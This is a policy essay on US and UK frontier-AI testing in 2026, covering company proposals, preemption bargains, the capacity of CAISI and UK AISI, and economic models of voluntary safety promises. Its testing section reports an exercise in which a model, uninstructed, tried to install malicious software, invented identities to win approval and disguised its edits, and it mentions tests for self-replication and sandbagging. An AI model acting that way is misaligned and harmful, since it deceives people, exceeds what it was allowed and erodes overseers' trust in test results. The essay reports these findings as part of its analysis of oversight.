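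Anthropic's plan suggests that Congress can pass an early mandate that is also competent. Companies would do their own assessments and outside evaluators would review them within months, while the government builds its own testing capacity. An agency could revise the criteria for coverage every year, which partly addresses the worry about rigid statutes. But until government testers are ready, the reviews would be less independent because developers would hire their own examiners, and Anthropic itself warns in its framework that some might shop around for a lenient one.

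### Anthropic's change of mind

Anthropic turned against voluntary action gradually. In 2025 it supported California's frontier AI law, SB 53, which required companies to publish information that several already published voluntarily. Competition was its main reason. Without the law, Anthropic wrote, developers of increasingly powerful models might have growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programs. In December 2025 it added that the law would stop companies from quietly abandoning their commitments.

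Two developments in 2026 pushed Anthropic further toward supporting government testing. First, Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's summary of its June proposals, says that transparency alone is no longer sufficient. Second, from roughly the summer, AI began to contribute much more to building the next generation of AI, and Amodei concluded that safety work could not keep up unless the whole industry slowed down. A company that slows down alone gives up some of its lead, possibly to a more careless rival.

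Amodei still thinks voluntary action is useful for setting an example. He says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take much more interest in it. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who has followed the industry closely, doubts that this is worthwhile overall. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he points out that Anthropic has to race toward superintelligence to lead on safety, and so pushes its competitors to move faster on both.

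Sacks would leave the matter to the companies. In September he answered Amodei and Altman with "go ahead". Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces a post in which he wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI are the frontier, so they can slow it down without asking anyone. He added that product liability already threatens them with enormous costs if a model enables a major cyberattack, and that customers avoid models that behave unpredictably. He said that demanding a favored set of rules as a condition of slowing down would look like blackmail.

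Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks without anyone's permission. It also plans to try a 14-day wait before a new frontier model can help with research on later ones. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The difference between the 14-day wait and the one he wants in law roughly measures how much longer Anthropic is willing to wait if its competitors have to wait too.

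Liability also has limits, because it mostly works after the damage is done and a company cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth. Amodei wants to keep existing liability and add regulation, and says that complying with the new rules should not protect a company from being sued.

### Trading testing for preemption

Since March 2025, OpenAI has gone from offering the government voluntary cooperation to offering mandatory evaluations and annual audits, while still asking for relief from state law. Other people have proposed similar bargains. In October 2025 Dean Ball, a policy writer who had worked in the Trump administration, suggested in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* that companies be required to disclose how they handle severe risks, in exchange for three years in which states could not pass several kinds of AI law. R Street Institute's *AI Preemption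 in Exchange for Unconstitutional Online Safety Bills* (2026) describes a trade that would have had little to do with testing models, which the White House was reportedly considering by June 2026. Tech firms would have gotten some preemption of state law for backing a package of online safety bills.

Companies have an interest in one set of rules. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a tech trade group, told a panel in December that inconsistent state requirements could burden small businesses most and push some services out of certain states. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Schruers cared more about a harmonized national approach than about preemption itself. His association also estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through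 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that this estimate rests on the association's own assumptions about faster AI adoption.

The main problem with trading state preemption for federal testing is timing. States could lose their powers on the day the law takes effect, while CAISI would need years to hire staff and develop tests. The Institute for Security and Technology found that OpenAI's blueprint specified preemption in far more detail than the measurement methods, thresholds and assessors that the rest of the plan depends on. If Congress then failed to fund CAISI, the companies would still have preemption and the public would have gained little in return. OpenAI says preemption should come with the federal framework "in place", which leaves open whether CAISI has to be ready by then. Congress could settle this by delaying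 preemption until CAISI can carry out the evaluations.

Even a temporary freeze on state laws can do harm. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected to a proposed freeze, saying "three years is a lifetime in AI". He had withdrawn his own transparency bill earlier in the year, after the White House wrote to Utah's Senate majority leader calling it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

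Anthropic's position on federal preemption of state AI rules has shifted. Its June framework opposed preemption unless the federal law was at least as strong as its own proposals. Its October draft would have overridden state rules in three areas and let the government stop a model only through a judge. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the compromise in a statement that thezvi quotes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any bill that doesn't constrain regulation at either the state or the federal level. He promised to revise the preemption language and said the draft would not affect export controls, which Commerce had used against Anthropic in June. By the end of November, Amodei wanted any federal bill to mainly set minimum standards, with states free to go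 further in most areas.

### Telling sincere requests from strategic ones

A company can believe the argument for government testing and still profit from the rules it proposes. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine but points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to go public. The useful question for lawmakers is whether a company will keep supporting testing even when the terms no longer favor it.

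A company's support for government funding is weak evidence that it wants more than good publicity, because taxpayers would pay for a bigger CAISI budget. An offer of its own staff and computing power is stronger evidence because the company pays for them, although Anthropic made its offer on the day that Commerce lifted the controls.

Who can publish the results is more revealing, because a company that wants testing mainly for reassurance will try to control the announcement. On paper, Anthropic gives up more control than OpenAI, since its evaluators could publish their own criticism, while OpenAI's blueprint makes the developer responsible for disclosing CAISI's findings.

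A request for mandatory access is stronger evidence when it comes earlier and has fewer conditions. Amodei was calling for compulsory testing in 2024, before the incidents of 2026 made the idea popular. OpenAI's request came later and depends on CAISI being ready. Under its proposal, a bad result could embarrass the developer but would not prevent it from releasing the model.

Lobbying on specific bills is probably the best evidence, because a company has to accept or reject actual wording. Anthropic backed the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. In September 2026 it supported a frontier safety bill in Massachusetts, while OpenAI objected to the AI language and suggested a requirement like the one in Illinois, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. But OpenAI endorsed four pending California bills that same month, and its lobbyists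 were reportedly backing provisions of the FRONTIER Act in Congress.

Political spending follows a similar pattern, with some complications. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that favors AI safety rules and opposes groups funded by OpenAI's investors, Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI benefits from its investors' spending, though the money is not its own. Meta put $65 million into its political campaign on AI before the midterm elections, then took back $25 million. Elon Musk's xAI sued over Colorado's AI law, and the state replaced it with a milder one before any court ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Musk nonetheless welcomed Amodei's September proposal.

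The October draft is the strongest evidence against Anthropic. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, at first called it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act in important ways. *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, quotes him explaining that the draft gave officials almost no power to write detailed rules and a weaker emergency shutdown power. He acknowledged that someone who took safety seriously might still want to limit those powers if they feared a president would abuse them. That was a reasonable worry for Anthropic after June. He also thought the draft gave auditors better access than the FRONTIER Act did.

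By November 30 Bullock had lost patience. He praised Amodei's new essay but said that Anthropic had supported only one federal bill, its own, which did none of the sensible things in the essay. As a test, he proposed writing the strong federal bill that Amodei describes and having Anthropic say publicly whether it supports it. He predicted that the company would keep opposing strong safety laws, but said he would love to be wrong.

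## What government testing capacity consists of, and what it has delivered

Anthropic and OpenAI both want the US government to become good at testing AI models, so it matters how well governments can already do this. Testing capacity consists of the specialists, money, computing power, secure facilities and working copy of the model that a government needs to find out what the model can do. It is separate from authority, which is the legal power to demand a model its developer would rather withhold, to publish test results, and to delay or block a release.

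AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* compares AI with American car safety, where the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars with dummies inside, publishes the data and sets national standards.

The US Commerce Department keeps its capacity to test AI models and its authority to restrict them in separate offices. In June 2026 it had the legal power to force Anthropic to withdraw Fable and Mythos, and its staff at CAISI could test them. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the shutdown, but that its evaluations had little influence on the outcome. The decision came out of a struggle among people with influence over the president, including David Sacks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles.

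The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government testing body, has far more capacity than CAISI but no more authority. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute cannot compel a company to share a model and relies on developers' goodwill. Giving it that power would take legislation.

### What the work requires

*A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a Federation of American Scientists policy memo that proposes an enlarged CAISI, gives one of the few public cost estimates for this kind of institution. It calls for 80 to 150 technical staff, $67 million to $155 million a year to run the center, and another $155 million to $275 million to set it up. The staff would need unusual skills, and the companies under test want to hire the same people. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026)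 reports that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. UK AISI has recruited well despite lower salaries, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, so pay is not the only factor in recruitment.

The memo estimates computing needs at 128 to 512 advanced AI chips, compared with the 16,000 Meta used to train one of its Llama models. That estimate may be too low for some tests. In July 2026 UK AISI warned that readers of cyber test results should check how much computing power the testers used, because tests run with little computing power can make a model seem less capable than it is. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes the institute's conclusion that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". A model that fails to break into a network in ten attempts may succeed in a thousand, so a poorly funded testing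 body could report in good faith that a dangerous model is safe.

Secure facilities are the slowest part to build. Some tests require the model's weights, the files that contain everything it has learned, and a government that holds them becomes a target for foreign spies. The Federation of American Scientists memo recommends a core facility that has no connection to outside networks and can withstand attacks by other states. Without one, it argues, the center could not safely host the weights, which would severely limit its tests.

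The memo treats authority as a separate matter. It says existing law may be enough for the center's main work, and asks the White House to study whether the center should also be able to demand access to models, issue subpoenas or oversee large computing facilities. Without the power to demand access, a government that had everything else on the list would still need developers' consent to test their models.

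### A voluntary evaluation from agreement to release

An evaluation begins with an agreement that a company signs before anyone has a particular model in mind. CAISI's agreements cover testing before and after release, as well as joint research. NIST says they also support testing in classified environments, and that CAISI renegotiated the earlier agreements to reflect directives from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. UK AISI also has access agreements with the major developers. These agreements set the terms for sharing models, but each company still chooses which ones to share.

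When a new model is nearly ready, the developer gives the testers access, often to a version with the safeguards reduced or removed. To check whether the safeguards work, the testers also need the version meant for the public.

Tests of hacking ability include security puzzles, searches for software flaws, and long tasks in which each step depends on the one before. For biology and chemistry, testers look at uplift, meaning how much a model helps people do beyond what they could do without it. They also study ways around restrictions. In October 2026, for example, UK AISI published a test of whether coding agents could rebuild specialized biological AI tools from limited information. Controls on who may use such a tool are less effective if an agent can make a copy.

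UK AISI also tests for abilities that a model would need to escape human control. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of testing, reports that success rates on its self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. AISI also tests for sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. If a model were good at sandbagging, all its other test results would be less reliable.

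Testing can itself go wrong. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* describes an exercise in which Anthropic's Mythos model tried to install malicious software, invented identities to persuade people to approve it, and then rewrote files to make them look harmless. Nobody had instructed it to do any of this. Researchers stopped the exercise after about an hour. The target was a real software project outside the institute, though the institute says no harm resulted. Secure facilities therefore have to prevent models from affecting outside systems, in addition to preventing theft.

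The testers then report to the developer in private. In the United States, specialists from other agencies contribute through the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI convenes on AI and national security. The developer decides which flaws to fix, whether to let the testers try again, and when to release the model. Eastern Eye points out that UK AISI, unlike a regulator, does not approve or ban anything. The same is true of CAISI.

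The public learns about this testing mostly from the model card or system card, a document in which the developer describes a new model and the tests it went through.

### CAISI and UK AISI compared

The British figures below come mainly from UK AISI itself and from DSIT (2026), the annual report of its parent department. The American ones come from NIST, Transformer and AP.

| | CAISI | UK AISI |
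|---|---|---|
| Money per year | $10 million, or about $15 million in 2026 with a loan | £66 million |
| Staff | Less than a third of UK AISI's | More than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams |
| Computing power | No comparable figure published | Priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing |
| Tests reported | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 | More than 30 advanced models by the 2025–26 annual report |
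| Published findings | Assessments of models until June 2026, then none | A trends report in December 2025 and research through the autumn of 2026 |
| Flaws credited in the cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable | None | Several in each |
| Power to demand, delay or block a model | None | None |

AP puts UK AISI's budget at about eight times CAISI's, while Transformer puts it at almost six times. Transformer includes a $10 million federal loan that CAISI is spending over two years, and AP counts only the annual appropriation. The gap is likely to widen. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported in October that UK AISI would receive another £120 million. Several bills in Congress would give CAISI more money, but none has passed.

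UK AISI is already about the size that the Federation of American Scientists memo recommends for the United States, where most of the leading developers are.

CAISI's count of 40 and UK AISI's count of 30 are hard to compare. CAISI counts evaluations, including those of models already on the market, while UK AISI counts models, and a single model can go through several evaluations. The higher count therefore does not show that CAISI, the smaller body, does more work.

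The flaws credited in the companies' own documents are better evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic gain nothing by inventing flaws in their safeguards and crediting a government with finding them. Both name UK AISI repeatedly and never CAISI, so British testers probably did find more. A lack of talent is an unlikely explanation, since Transformer's sources say that CAISI has some of the strongest technical people in Washington, among them Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI. But CAISI has fewer people than UK AISI, and it may focus more on measuring dangerous abilities than on breaking safeguards. Some of its findings may also be classified, so public documents could not mention them.

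### How the White House took hold of CAISI

Since April 2026 CAISI has had three leaders and stopped speaking publicly. That month the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days into the job. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, which cites the Washington Post, officials had realized that Burns used to work for Anthropic, with which the administration was then feuding. The administration had announced no rule against former employees testing their old company's models when it hired him. Such a rule is defensible, but most people who know how to test frontier models have worked at the few companies that build them.

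Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, took over a week later and resigned in July. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has also run the center since then.

In May, White House officials told CAISI to take down its announcement of the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. In June they told it to stop publishing assessments of models, though testing inside the government continued. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, gave the June instruction, which was to last while agencies carried out Trump's June 2 executive order. Some officials thought the executive order had assigned a new group to do work CAISI was already doing.

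The agencies had finished the order's testing framework by August 1, but in November AP found that the center was still not publishing its test results. Members of Congress had been asking why since August. NIST still publishes draft guidance on testing methods.

By then, the center was moving toward White House oversight. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior officials would answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. The report also said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to help manage the center. On November 8, AP reported, citing two anonymous former officials, that the White House had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to one of its offices.

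Critics told AP that the arrangement could let the White House alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring the center more influence and money. The June episode gives them a fair argument, because CAISI was deep inside the Commerce Department then, and the people deciding about Fable barely used its work. A White House official gave a similar reason for the October plan, saying that problems coordinating with Commerce showed the need to bring CAISI's leaders closer to where decisions are made.

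UK AISI also has close ties to the head of government, as its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is the prime minister's adviser on AI. Nobody has stopped the institute from publishing, so such ties need not silence a testing body. CAISI's particular weakness is that no statute protects its right to publish, and officials could suspend that right by asking. An informal reporting line makes this worse, because outsiders cannot easily tell who gave an instruction.

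### How many reviews run at once

The number of models under review at any moment depends on how often they arrive and how long each one stays. Suppose that developers submit six models in three months, or 90 days, and that each review takes 30 days. The average number in progress is the arrival rate multiplied by the length of a review:

6 models ÷ 90 days × 30 days = 2 reviews at once

With a 90-day window and the same arrivals, it becomes:

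6 models ÷ 90 days × 90 days = 6 reviews at once

The rate is realistic. If CAISI carried out its 40 or so evaluations between its first agreements in August 2024 and May 2026, it averaged about two a month. The draft of Trump's June order set a 90-day window, and the final version set a 30-day window.

Tripling the review window does not necessarily triple the work. If one review needs 300 days of specialists' time, ten people can do it in 30 days, or three or four people in 90. Six reviews a quarter take 1,800 days of work either way, enough to occupy 20 people for the whole quarter. The longer window does triple the number of unreleased models the government has to guard at any one time, and each company waits three times as long. If the testers use the extra time to run more tests, with ten people on each model throughout, they need 60 people instead of 20.

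These are averages, but companies don't space their releases evenly. Suppose all six models arrive in the same week at a center with 20 specialists. The center can review two at a time and finish the last pair on day 90, or it can spread its people across all six and finish none before then. If developers may release after 30 days whether or not the review is finished, at least four models could go out without a complete review.

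OpenAI's June blueprint for a federal law contains a deadline of that kind. In its markup of the blueprint, the Institute for Security and Technology concludes that the mandatory test "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". A mandate without enough testers would work much like a voluntary program, but the public might think the testing had been done.

To promise a 30-day review even in the busiest week, the center would need 60 specialists, who would have no reviews to do for the next two months. That looks wasteful unless they have other useful work. UK AISI's staff also research safeguards and ways to control AI systems, which gives them work between releases and probably makes them better testers.

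### Flaws fixed and officials informed

The clearest achievement of voluntary access is that companies have fixed flaws before the public could exploit them. In a written answer in March 2026, Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, told Parliament that UK AISI had found many vulnerabilities that developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic dealt with before release (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the number at dozens. A minister has an interest in praising his own institute, but the developers' model cards support his account.

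It is less clear how much safer the fixes made the models. For certain kinds of malicious request, UK AISI found that experts needed 40 times more effort to get around one model's safeguards than those of another model released six months earlier. But this comparison covers only two models, and the developers were also improving their safeguards for their own reasons, so it cannot show how much the institute contributed. The same report says the institute's testers found vulnerabilities in every system they tried. Testing before Fable's launch did not prevent the bypass that Amazon's researchers found. Outside testing seems to make attacks take more time and effort, which is useful because many attackers will give up.

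UK AISI has also produced Inspect, free software for running evaluations. Several other national institutes use it, as do independent testers, including some in the United States.

Government testing has also helped some officials understand the technology better. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it. He was citing a letter from UK AISI. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the institute's judgment that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, a conclusion the institute called highly uncertain. Burnham also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and plans to seek an international agreement when Britain leads the G20 in 2027.

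A government that depended on company briefings would have found it harder to form its own view. But Burnham could only make requests of the developers. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he asked them to be transparent and offered the institute's help with independent evaluation.

### Where voluntary access stops

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until American agencies had reviewed them, which showed that Britain could lose access even if no company wanted to end it. A senior US official explained the request by saying that the developers were "American companies", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Anthropic had not given the institute Mythos 5.1, which the company said was available only to a set of US organizations. OpenAI had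 let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before release. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

The institute regained access after 17 days and was soon testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Narayan acknowledged that this access might not last. "When you’re reliant on someone else’s technology, you have to be clear-eyed," he said in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. A British law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it could not oblige an American company to defy an American export control, so legal authority would solve only part of the problem for a country without major developers of its own.

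Neither CAISI nor UK AISI can stop a release. Hatheway argues that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight. She also doubts CAISI's independence, because it describes itself as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government. However, a company may be more willing to hand over an unprotected model and discuss its weaknesses if testers can't block its release. This argument is weaker for CAISI than for UK AISI, because CAISI's parent department has already used its own powers to force a model off the market.

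What the public learns from government testing depends on other people's permission. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* names two models whose assessments CAISI had published, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, both Chinese. For American models, the public usually has to rely on the company's account of what the government found, as it did with Fable's repaired safeguards. Britain's institute published its letter warning about losing control of AI at Burnham's request, on the day he spoke about it.

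## How the threat of law shapes voluntary promises

Neither CAISI nor UK AISI can make a developer hand over a model or repair one, so developers need some other reason to cooperate. Economists who study pollution have long pointed to one such reason, the threat of regulation, which is the chance that binding rules will follow if voluntary action falls short. A company that expects a law may do part of what the law would require in order to avoid the rest. Their theory helps to estimate how large that part will be and shows when a government would do better to reject a company's promise and wait for the law.

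### One company and one possible law

*Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998) models a regulator bargaining with a polluter when both know that a law may pass if they fail to agree. The same reasoning applies to AI safeguards.

Suppose a developer can choose any safeguard level x from 0 to 10. Level x costs the company x squared, so level 5 costs 25 and level 10 costs 100. Each level costs more to add than the last because the company takes the cheapest measures first. Congress is considering a law that would require level 10, and the law will pass with probability p. Officials offer to drop the law if the company promises some level now.

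A company that refuses expects to pay 100 × p on average. A company that accepts pays x². It will therefore accept any promise that satisfies

x² ≤ 100 × p, or x ≤ 10 × √p

If a law requiring safety level 10 has a 25% chance of passing, refusing to promise anything costs the company 25 on average, so it will promise any level up to 5. Waiting for the law would produce level 10 a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 2.5. On average, the promise can therefore deliver twice as much safety as waiting for the law, and the company is no worse off. This works because costs rise steeply with the safety level, so level 5 for certain costs the company as much as a one-in-four chance of level 10.

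The company would prefer to promise less than 5, and officials gain from anything above 2.5. Where they end up between those figures depends on who bargains better. In Fleckinger and Glachant's model (*Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement When Firms Self-Regulate*, 2010), such a range always exists, partly because a deal also saves officials the work of pushing a bill through the legislature. Segerson and Miceli (*Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, 1997) likewise found that a single firm and a regulator can always reach a deal that benefits both, and that the firm generally agrees to a higher level when a law is more likely.

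The example so far assumes that the company keeps its promise. If it does so only with probability q, and a broken promise leaves no safeguards, a promise of 10 × √p yields q × 10 × √p on average, compared with 10 × p from waiting. The promise is better only if q is greater than √p, which is 50% in the example.

| Chance that the law passes | Highest promise the company accepts | Average level from waiting | How reliably the company must keep the promise |
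|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2 | 0.4 | More than 20% of the time |
| 25% | 5 | 2.5 | More than 50% |
| 64% | 8 | 6.4 | More than 80% |
| 81% | 9 | 8.1 | More than 90% |

A government that is unlikely to pass a law should accept even a fairly unreliable promise, although the promise will be small. When a law is likely, officials should give up the law only for a promise they have strong reason to trust. The figures in the last column also depend on officials getting the most the company would accept. If they settled for 4 in the example, the company would have to keep its word more than 62.5% of the time for the deal to be worthwhile.

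### What the example takes for granted

Several assumptions affect only the size of the promise. The table changes them one at a time, with the law's chance still at 25%.

| Assumption | Suppose instead that | Highest promise, instead of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Costs rise with the square of the safeguard level | Every extra level costs the same | 2.5 |
| Safeguards cost the same under a promise as under a law | The law would add paperwork costing 44 | 6 |
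| The company cares as much about later costs as present ones | It counts the cost of a future law at 64% | 4 |
| Officials would enforce the law fully | They would enforce it 36% of the time | 3 |
| The company gains nothing from the law | The law also restrains its rivals, which is worth 36 to the company | 4 |

If each level of safeguards costs a company the same under a promise as under a law, the promise yields exactly what waiting for the law would, and any unreliability in the promise makes it worse than waiting. The paperwork case reflects a common argument for voluntary agreements, that companies can choose the cheapest way to reach the goal. The rivals case fits the developers who have asked for mandatory testing. A company that partly wants a law will do less to avoid one, though it may adopt the safeguards for other reasons.

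To reach a deal, both sides also have to agree roughly on how likely the law is. If the company puts the chance at 10%, it will promise no more than about 3.2. Officials who put it at 40% will want at least 4, so there is no deal, even though both sides reason correctly from their own estimates.

Another assumption is that each level of safeguards is worth as much to the public as the one before. This is roughly true of many kinds of pollution, where half the soot does about half the harm. It is less plausible for the security of a model's weights, because a thief needs only one way in. If protection works only from level 8 up, a one-in-four chance of the law is better than a reliable promise of level 5, which is worth nothing. The company would promise level 8 only if the chance of the law were at least 64%.

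For AI, the most important assumption is probably that a promise ends the threat of law for good. The 50% threshold depends on it, because once officials have given up the law, a broken promise leaves the public with nothing. If officials can instead go back to Congress with the same one-in-four chance of passing the law, the public loses only time. The company also has a reason to keep its promise, since breaking a promise of 5 saves it 25 but brings back an expected cost of 25. If outsiders catch only half of broken promises, though, the expected cost of breaking one falls to 12.5, and the company will keep promises only up to about 3.5.

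A threat that stays the same whatever the company does doesn't work either. A company that keeps a promise of 5 and still faces a 25% chance of the law expects to pay 43.75, compared with 25 if it does nothing. Officials therefore need a threat that goes away when the company keeps its word and comes back when it doesn't. Legislatures are bad at this because one Congress cannot bind the next. The White House accord's line about codifying its steps leaves companies unsure whether keeping the accord would make a law less likely or serve as the basis for one.

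### When a likelier law brings a smaller promise

In the example, nobody can change how likely the law is to pass. In practice, activists, officials and companies all try to, and when they do, a stronger threat does not always produce more voluntary action.

*Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2004) replaces the bargaining official with an advocacy group that must pay for a campaign before Congress will consider a law. The industry moves first. It can adopt enough safeguards that the campaign is no longer worth the group's money, or it can do nothing and risk a law. Adopting fewer safeguards than it takes to prevent the campaign is a waste, because the campaign goes ahead anyway.

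Suppose a campaign costs the group as much as one safeguard level is worth to it. With the numbers used above, their rule then means that the group will campaign only if the chance that the law passes, multiplied by the improvement it would bring in safeguard levels, is more than one.

| Chance that the law passes | Safeguards needed to prevent the campaign | Their cost | Expected cost of doing nothing | What the company does |
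|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 2 | 4 | 12.5 | Adopts 2 |
| 25% | 6 | 36 | 25 | Nothing |
| 50% | 8 | 64 | 50 | Nothing |
| 80% | 8.75 | 76.6 | 80 | Adopts 8.75 |

When the law is unlikely, a company can keep campaigners from pushing for it by making a small voluntary commitment. When the law is nearly certain, the company voluntarily does almost everything the law would require and saves a little money. Between these extremes, placating the campaigners costs too much, and the law is too uncertain to prompt the company to act. In this example, a government that raised the probability of the law from 12.5% to 50% would eliminate voluntary safeguards, though the law itself would be much more likely.

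The same paper offers a reason why companies sometimes act when no law is expected. They may not know how determined the activists are, and when the range of possible determination is narrow, it can be in their interest to do enough to satisfy even the most determined. Its example is American companies that cut greenhouse gas emissions in the early 2000s while the Bush administration rejected mandatory limits.

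Fleckinger and Glachant found that companies can exploit the way officials respond to voluntary action. In their model, officials decide how hard to push for a law, and they push less when a company has already adopted some safeguards, because they have less to gain. Suppose the company moves first to level 2, and the chance of the law falls in proportion to what the law would add, from 25% to 20%. The most the company will then accept in a negotiated agreement falls from 5 to about 4.8. The drop is small here, but the company has weakened the government's position by doing something that looks public-spirited.

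This result depends on the order of events and on what officials can influence. Fleckinger and Glachant found that early voluntary action makes society better off if officials can legislate but cannot offer an agreement. If officials can affect how strict the law is but not whether it passes, early action leaves society no better or worse off.

In the United States, voluntary programs have often replaced laws that failed to pass. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2000) describes how the Clinton administration proposed an energy tax in 1993, lost to a coalition of about 1,400 lobbies, and then introduced a climate plan built on subsidies and voluntary programs. An environmental group complained at the time that the plan had "no prospect of hammers or sticks". Companies joined such programs for the free technical advice and the publicity.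 In Lyon and Maxwell's model, which draws on this history, a government that can't pass a law pays companies a small subsidy to take part, and an industry that faces no chance of a law does nothing voluntarily on its own.

The US framework for testing AI models before release looks more like these climate programs than like the bargain in the first example. Developers who take part get a say in the rules and some official backing, and in June 2026 no bill was close to passing that the framework could have replaced. These benefits act as a subsidy, which attracts the companies that can take part at low cost. Lyon and Maxwell add that a subsidy can't push anyone out of business, whereas a pollution tax makes the least efficient firms close. Similarly, a careless AI developer that can't afford proper safeguards would keep operating under a voluntary program.

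*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) provides real-world evidence that threats work. It measured the threat of regulation by membership in conservation groups and found that companies in the United States cut their releases of toxic chemicals more where the threat grew. The measure is indirect. People who join conservation groups also complain to newspapers and choose what to buy, so some of the effect may come from pressure unrelated to law.

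Voluntary action can also postpone a law that would eventually pass. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a theoretical article on boycotts and self-regulation, finds that letting companies regulate themselves saves administrative costs but causes delay. Delay matters more when regulating AI than when regulating most pollutants, because the models a law would cover may be obsolete within a year.

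### Six companies and one failure

Six companies signed the White House accord. Suppose that each will keep its promise with a probability of 90%, and that what one does has no effect on the others. The chance that all six keep their promises is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.53

On average, 5.4 of the six companies keep their promises. If they had promised to cut pollution, the public would get 90% of the promised cut, which is a good result. But if a single careless company can release something that harms everyone, such as a model that builds a botnet no one can shut down, the 47% chance that at least one company breaks its promise matters more than the average. For a 90% chance that all six promises hold, each company would have to be more than 98% likely to keep its own.

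A broken promise does not always lead to disaster. If one in twenty leads to a serious incident, the chance of at least one incident among the six is about 3%. That might be tolerable for an incident that takes a few websites offline, but would be far too high for one that starts a pandemic.

The companies' choices are also unlikely to be independent. Competitive pressure could affect all six at once, so they would tend to keep or break their promises together. If each company is still 90% reliable, the chance that all six keep their promises is then higher than 53%, but failures tend to involve several companies. Imitation is worse, because if one company's lapse persuades the others that the promise no longer counts, their reliability falls below 90%.

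Companies may also decline to join an agreement. Segerson and Miceli found that when several firms are involved, each firm's temptation to let others do the work can make an agreement less likely. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, showed that part of an industry may still have reason to join. In the earlier example, a law with a 25% chance of passing would cost each of six companies 25 on average. Suppose officials will drop the law if the industry's safeguards add up to 18.

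- Four companies can do this at 4.5 each, which costs each of them about 20, less than the 25 they expect from the law.
- If one of the four leaves, the other three would need 6 each at a cost of 36. They would give up and everyone would face the law again, so nobody leaves.
- If a fifth company joined, it could leave again without harming the deal, so it has no reason to stay.

Suppose four companies join a voluntary commitment and two stay out. If the commitment is to reduce pollution, this is unfair but it works, because the total reduction is what matters. Where one company's failure harms everyone, the two outsiders can undo what the other four have achieved. An industry-wide total is therefore the wrong target for catastrophic risks, and officials would have to revive the threat of law whenever even one capable developer stayed out.

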